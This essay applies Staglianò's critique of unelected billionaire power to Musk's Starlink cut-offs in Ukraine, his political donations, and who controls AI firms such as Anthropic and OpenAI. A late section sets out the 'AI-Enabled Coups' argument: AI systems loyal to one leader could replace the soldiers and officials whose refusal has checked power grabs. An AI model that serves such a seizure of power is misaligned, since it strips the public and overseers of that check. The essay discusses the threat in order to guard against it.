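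Giving every share one vote would not help those users much anyway. Amazon already does this, and Bezos owns less than a tenth of the company, so the other shareholders could remove him, but customers and warehouse workers cannot. At Meta, equal voting would transfer power from Zuckerberg to other investors, above all to large fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock. Investors might even prefer a more addictive feed. Users had no say when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, and equal voting would not have given them one.

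The note compares the board with a parliament, so its concern is accountability to the public. Law can do more for the public than changing the company's share structure. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post and lets users appeal to an outside body, though that body's decision does not bind the company. This gives Italians some accountability, but it works best for individual deleted posts and does much less about the design of a feed that billions of people see.

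### Musk and Starlink

Staglianò's best example of power without office is Musk's satellite network, Starlink. In the Einaudi prologue, he calls the third slide of his stage show the most prophetic because he used it to warn of the risks in Musk's decision to supply Starlink to Ukraine. He adds that American media gave the same warning almost a year later.

His verdict on the supply itself, "right in substance, but not in method", is a little harsh on the method. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025), Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister of Ukraine, publicly asked Musk for Starlink two days after the Russian invasion of February 2022. Musk announced ten hours later that the service was active. SpaceX, his rocket company, had already discussed the idea with the US government. Poland later bought about half of Ukraine's 50,000 terminals. Elected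 governments had therefore asked for the service and helped to pay for it, but Musk could still restrict it, and nobody in Ukraine could overrule him.

Three people who knew of the order told Reuters that Musk did restrict it that September, instructing a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces went dark and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

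SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error, and Musk had written months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". The sources for the order are anonymous, and Reuters could not establish exactly when Musk gave it or how long the outage lasted. A signals specialist remembered the outage lasting several hours, while a drone expert remembered several days. Still, the account is hard to dismiss because sources inside SpaceX and people near the front describe the same event.

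This episode is easy to confuse with a more famous one in Crimea, where the evidence against Musk is weaker. In his 2023 biography, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson corrected this within days (Hetzner, 2023, *Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one*). Coverage there was already off, and Musk had refused a request to turn it on. According to a correction in the *Washington Post*, quoted by The Daily Wire, the blocked zone extended 100 km from the Crimean coast.

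Musk argued that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In a clarification that Snopes (2023) reproduces, Isaacson wrote that Musk was "probably" right to expect a major war. Musk also said that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval. A private company is surely entitled to decline to take part in an attack. But SpaceX was wrong to keep the limits of its coverage secret, because the Ukrainians planned the operation without knowing where their signal would end.

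Kherson was worse because soldiers were already relying on the service when they lost it. Musk reportedly feared that Ukrainian advances might provoke a nuclear attack, a reasonable fear that some senior American officials shared. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon but got few explanations. Even if Musk judged the danger correctly, a company owner should not have been able to make that judgement for a country at war. If Reuters is right, what Staglianò warned about happened in the year he published *Gigacapitalisti*, but the public didn't learn of it for almost three years.

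States have since obtained somewhat more control. The US Department of Defense signed a contract for Ukraine's coverage in 2023, and Starlink later helped Ukraine against Russian units using smuggled or other unauthorised terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX agreed with Kyiv to disconnect terminals not registered with the Ukrainian authorities, as Kolomychenko (2026) writes for the Carnegie think tank. Fedorov, by then defence minister, had asked for the block, and his ministry approved the white list of permitted devices, according to The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper.

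The Star found some evidence of Russian retreats east of Zaporizhzhia, while OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, reported that Russian communications had deteriorated but Russian troops were still advancing in several other places. The block probably helped Ukraine without transforming the war. A government now decided who belonged on the list, though SpaceX still switched the service on and off.

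Other governments want to avoid relying on Musk's goodwill. Reuters reported in 2025 that Italy was considering Starlink for secure official communications, but President Sergio Mattarella was unconvinced it would be safe from Musk's interference. Taiwan, worried about Musk's business in China, was developing its own satellites, and Poland was using several providers. These precautions are sensible but expensive, and Ukraine could hardly have switched providers in the middle of an offensive. SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while its nearest European rival, OneWeb, had about 650.

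### What Musk's political money bought

Musk spent over $291 million on Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024, according to *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence* (Cameron, 2026). Trump then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team with orders to cut federal spending. Money was probably not the only reason, but few non-donors would have received such a job. Musk was neither elected nor confirmed by the Senate, yet his team cut programmes and dismissed staff across the government. A federal judge has since ruled that DOGE's access to sensitive personnel data was illegal.

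The job made Musk more accountable in one respect, because the president could dismiss him. It would have been far harder for Trump to replace Musk's spacecraft, which carries American astronauts. Musk left the job at the end of May 2025 and soon quarrelled with Trump, who threatened his companies' government contracts. Musk threatened in return to retire the spacecraft, then withdrew the threat, and they later made up.

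Voters have rejected Musk more plainly. In April 2025 his preferred candidate lost a race for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and weeks later he promised to do "a lot less" political spending. But he became the largest donor of the 2026 midterm elections. Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, counted $445.6 million up to 14 October. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) cites a later Bloomberg total, and Porter (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*, gives $515 million. The later counts add $41 million from the end of the campaign, but they still differ in what they include.

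More than $200 million went to Texas, where the Republican Senate candidate, Ken Paxton, lost to James Talarico. No Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1988. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, lost too, and Democrats took both houses of Congress. PBS News' *Elon Musk gambled $445 million to boost Republicans in the midterms* (2026) judged it the worst return on investment of the elections. Porter reports that 44 of the 106 candidates Musk backed lost. Most of them therefore won, but that is weak evidence of his influence if many were running in safe seats. Musk said afterwards that he felt "pretty foolish", but added that the result might have been much worse without his money, which nobody can rule out.

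The political scientist Alex Keena told Rogelberg (2026), in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'*, that large donations mainly determine which subjects a party talks about, so he thinks counting seats is the wrong way to judge their effect. This is plausible, since a candidate who hopes for Musk's money in 2028 has a reason to avoid offending him now, but it is hard to test, and Keena gives no example in his remarks of a Republican policy that changed because of Musk's donations. DOGE is firmer evidence of Musk's influence, but that influence depended on his candidate winning. Cameron thinks Musk's influence is declining abroad as well, after a period when commentators credited him with boosting the parties he favoured in Britain and Germany.

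Defeat cost Musk very little relative to his wealth. Feltri (2026), in *Troppi milionari*, wrote that SpaceX's stock market listing in June would make him the first person worth $1 trillion, and also more powerful and uncontrollable. Spending $515 million out of a fortune that size is like a household with $200,000 spending about $100. He can easily afford to try again after voters reject his candidates.

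Democrats plan to investigate Musk's businesses and his role in government when they take control of Congress in January 2027. They can compel witnesses to testify without Trump's consent, although he has threatened to veto everything they pass. They may also examine the merger of SpaceX and Tesla that Musk is considering. Cancelling his contracts would be harder. In 2025 SpaceX had about $22 billion in contracts with the United States government, and Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, was already asking for contractual guarantees that Musk would not cut off the government's service.

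## What the argument says about who controls AI

Six years before *Gigacapitalisti*, Staglianò (2016) wrote about machines doing human work in *Al posto tuo* ("In your place"). The book begins at Rome's Termini station, where the railway had closed eight of its twenty-four ticket windows and installed 104 self-service machines. Each machine sold about 500 tickets a day. A clerk sold about 200 in a shift and cost at least twice as much per year as a machine cost to buy and maintain. Even if the railway had replaced its machines every year, a ticket sold by a clerk would have cost it at least five times as much as one sold by a machine.

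Farm workers who lost their jobs to the plough eventually found work in factories. Staglianò thinks this way out has closed, because machines now replace office workers and professionals too. In *Lavoretti*, he names machine learning, in which software learns from examples, as part of what is new. He calls himself an enthusiast for the technology and writes that the web and robots are not unpredictable natural events like earthquakes. Festival della Mente's programme note for his 2016 talk, *That place is gone*, calls for "radical countermeasures".

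The forecasts Staglianò relied on have held up poorly. In slides for a talk about the book, he showed a World Economic Forum figure of five million jobs lost by 2020, but employment in most rich countries was at or near a record when the pandemic began. He may still turn out to be right, since today's machines can do far more office work than those of 2016.

*Al posto tuo* also connects machines to their owners. Staglianò writes that winner-takes-all markets have made inequality worse, citing Google, which handles over 90% of searches. He adds that Instagram served 300 million users with thirteen employees. With that staff, in 2012, it had about 30 million, still a remarkable number for so few people.

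These are his only known remarks on the subject. *Gigacapitalisti* came out before ChatGPT, and AI does not appear in the 2022 festival note, in the prologue where Staglianò (2024) summarises the book, or in the opening of *Tassare i milionari*. Applying his argument to today's AI companies is therefore an inference. Other Italian journalists have made a similar argument. Arcidiacono (2026), in *L’era dei tecno predatori, chi sono e cosa vogliono*, describes an elite of billionaires who control the web, the media and now AI.

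### Five parts of control

Control of AI has at least five parts. Shares give their owners a claim on profits, and voting rights give a say in shareholder decisions. Whoever appoints the board can have the chief executive dismissed. Suppliers of compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run models, limit what a developer can build. Lawmakers can forbid or require actions regardless of what the owners want. The four men most often associated with technology fortunes hold very different combinations of these forms of control.

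| | Shares | Votes | Board | Compute | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Largest owner of SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in 2026 | Controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes | Can choose SpaceX's directors | SpaceX's own data centres | No office; largest donor of the 2026 midterms |
| Zuckerberg | About 13% of Meta | About 61% | Can elect or remove any director | Meta's own data centres | No office; Meta lobbies |
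| Bezos | Under a tenth of Amazon; a stake in Project Prometheus, an AI start-up | One per Amazon share | Chairs Amazon's board but cannot choose it alone | Amazon's cloud and chips, which Amazon controls | No office; Amazon lobbies |
| Gates | About 1% of Microsoft when he last had to disclose it | One per share | Left Microsoft's board in 2020 | None of his own | No office; advises governments |

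The book's picture fits Musk and Zuckerberg well, Bezos less well, and Gates hardly at all. Amazon has a single class of shares, which gives Bezos no special power over the company. Fubini (2026), in *La tecno-oligarchia è realtà*, a column for *Corriere della Sera*, nonetheless groups him with Zuckerberg and Musk as founders with "superpowers" over their companies.

### Anthropic: control without the fortune

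Fubini's main subject is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It went public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. In Fubini's view, very few people there are accumulating authority in the name of what they think is good for humanity.

The fortunes of Anthropic's seven founders are modest by the book's standards. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million shares. At the offer price of $83, each holding is worth about $20 billion, a fiftieth of the trillion dollars attributed to Musk. Fubini puts the stake of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, at about 2%, but Lichtenberg's figures suggest it is 1.4%. This assumes that the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company, which would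 mean there are about 17 billion shares in total. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding.

Control rests on a separate set of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
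| F | A company formed by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic's founders got their extra votes only when the company listed, as The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported in advance. Anthropic warns buyers of class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

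The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to balance the founders. It can have up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees elect and can remove four of the seven directors, while the founders' share decides the other three. Those four could therefore outvote Amodei and presumably dismiss him as chief executive, but they could not remove him from the board.

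It is less clear whether the trust could stop the release of a dangerous model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can halt company decisions. But its share carries no vote on general matters, so its influence must come mainly through the directors it chooses. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), law professor Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to let the board decide on such a release.

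In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees agree. An empty board seat can weaken the trust too. In October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left the board evenly split between the trust's three directors and three others, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust was not public.

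The founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, and the trust then becomes the strongest body. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so outsiders could replace only about a third of them in a year. This protects the mission from a hostile buyer, but it also protects directors who do their job badly.

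Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, it must balance its shareholders' profits against that purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. The trustees elect their own successors, so they are no more answerable to the public than the founders are. Staglianò's complaint about unelected power therefore applies to Anthropic almost unchanged, although the founders' control does not depend on great personal wealth.

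### OpenAI: a power that failed once

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the formal checks are stronger. Since October 2025 a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the commercial company. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owned 26% of the shares and could appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in a memorandum with California's attorney general, who is an elected official, so the state's voters have indirect influence over the company.

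Normally, though, Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee chooses to intervene. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

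OpenAI's board has used its greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, once. On 17 November 2023 it removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. Altman had no shares in OpenAI that could have saved him. A later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. Even so, the episode is a warning about Anthropic's trust, which has not yet had to remove anyone, because a power of dismissal has little effect if the staff will follow the person dismissed.

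### Suppliers and states

Anthropic's dependence on compute gives other companies leverage over it. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, nearly seven times the $117 billion it expected to net from its listing and a concurrent private share sale. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing and still offers it up to $10 billion in further financing. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance the rent, bought about $1 billion. There is no evidence that either company has dictated a decision at Anthropic. But Google is a shareholder, a source of finance and a direct competitor, so Anthropic has good reason not to offend it, regardless of how many votes Google holds.

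Google fits the book's picture formally, but not in practice. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with extra votes and, according to il Mulino's *La trasformazione del capitalismo statunitense* (2025), still have the final say over its strategy. But a salaried chief executive runs the company, and if both founders gave up their votes, Google would still have its chips, data centres and search engine. Much of its power belongs to the company rather than to the founders, and a description of its owners would leave that out.

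In China the state can overrule the owners. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. AI developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek work under the same authorities. But state control over the owners does little for the public if nobody can hold the state accountable.

Staglianò wants elected governments to be able to overrule technology companies, which is a problem when a company is defending a limit on what the government can do to citizens. This happened in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. Staglianò's argument therefore works only if courts and legislatures, as well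 as ministers, have a say in such disputes.

### Why AI might concentrate power further

The more familiar part of the case is about size. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can attempt it, and those that succeed earn the money to train the next one. If the models also replace workers, as Staglianò predicted in *Al posto tuo*, income moves from wages to the owners of models and data centres. Tafani (2025) treats such concentration as a political question in *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale* ("Private governments and artificial intelligence"). The paper starts from a 1913 argument by Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, that choosing between regulated competition and regulated monopoly amounted to choosing a form of government.

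Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who might refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove that need, particularly if the systems were loyal to one leader.

The same reasoning applies to companies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. The disputed order to cut Starlink coverage in Ukraine reportedly went through a senior engineer, and people who knew about it later told reporters. A founder with automated staff would have fewer people to persuade and fewer witnesses. AI companies are also trying to automate their own research. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and the company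 expects to lose to its rivals without it.

This is the most serious extension of Staglianò's argument, because it explains how private power could grow even if fortunes stopped growing. The extension depends on AI systems obeying whoever runs them. Developers could instead train them to refuse illegal orders and let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, as *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends. Staff power also doesn't always favour accountability. In 2023, when the board that was supposed to supervise Altman fired him, OpenAI's employees used their power to reverse the decision.

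Competition is a reasonable reply to the argument about size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all leading AI companies, and customers can switch between them more easily than Facebook users can move to another network with their friends. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in three months, slow by its own standards. But competition also puts any one company that holds back a risky model at a disadvantage. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

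Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, protect better against being cut off. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. A government that ran one on its own computers would not depend on a founder's goodwill the way Ukraine did with Starlink. It would still need the computers, and the developer could stop publishing new versions. Nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous.

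Extra votes largely protect founders' control when their companies sell shares to pay for compute. In October 2026 KSL reported that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to fund its AI expansion. If Meta sold ordinary shares at $600 each, it would issue about 158 million, and Zuckerberg's portion of the votes would fall only from 61% to 59%. At Anthropic, new shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%.

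### What tax and antitrust would reach

A wealth tax can reduce an owner's shareholding, but it reduces their voting power only where votes come with shares. A 2% tax would wear down Zuckerberg's voting majority over about twenty years. It would have less effect on control at Anthropic, where a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. A founder who sold 2% of their remaining shares every year would take nearly two centuries to sell that many. The tax would still raise money that a government could spend on public data centres. But Zucman expects a worldwide tax on billionaires to raise roughly $200–250 billion a year, and at that rate it would take more than three years to match Anthropic's computing commitments alone.

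Antitrust law is more useful for compute. Competition authorities can object when a supplier buys a stake in a customer that is also its rival, or when a cloud company favours its own models. They can also stop a leading developer from buying the others. None of this would change who elects Anthropic's directors, and the Google cases suggest judges are reluctant to break up a company even after ruling against it.

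The book's two remedies don't change company law, which governs votes and board seats. Legislators could make founders' extra votes expire after a fixed number of years. Investors are unlikely to insist on this themselves, because American technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, according to research by the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Germany goes further by reserving half the supervisory board seats at its largest companies for employees, but this gives no say to users or to people whose jobs the product replaces.

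Regulation is the only one of these tools that works directly on decisions about models, whoever owns the company. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model and, if necessary, require it to withdraw the model from the European market. These powers apply whether a founder, a trust or a foundation approved the release. But the Commission could not stop an American company from training the model or using it in the United States.
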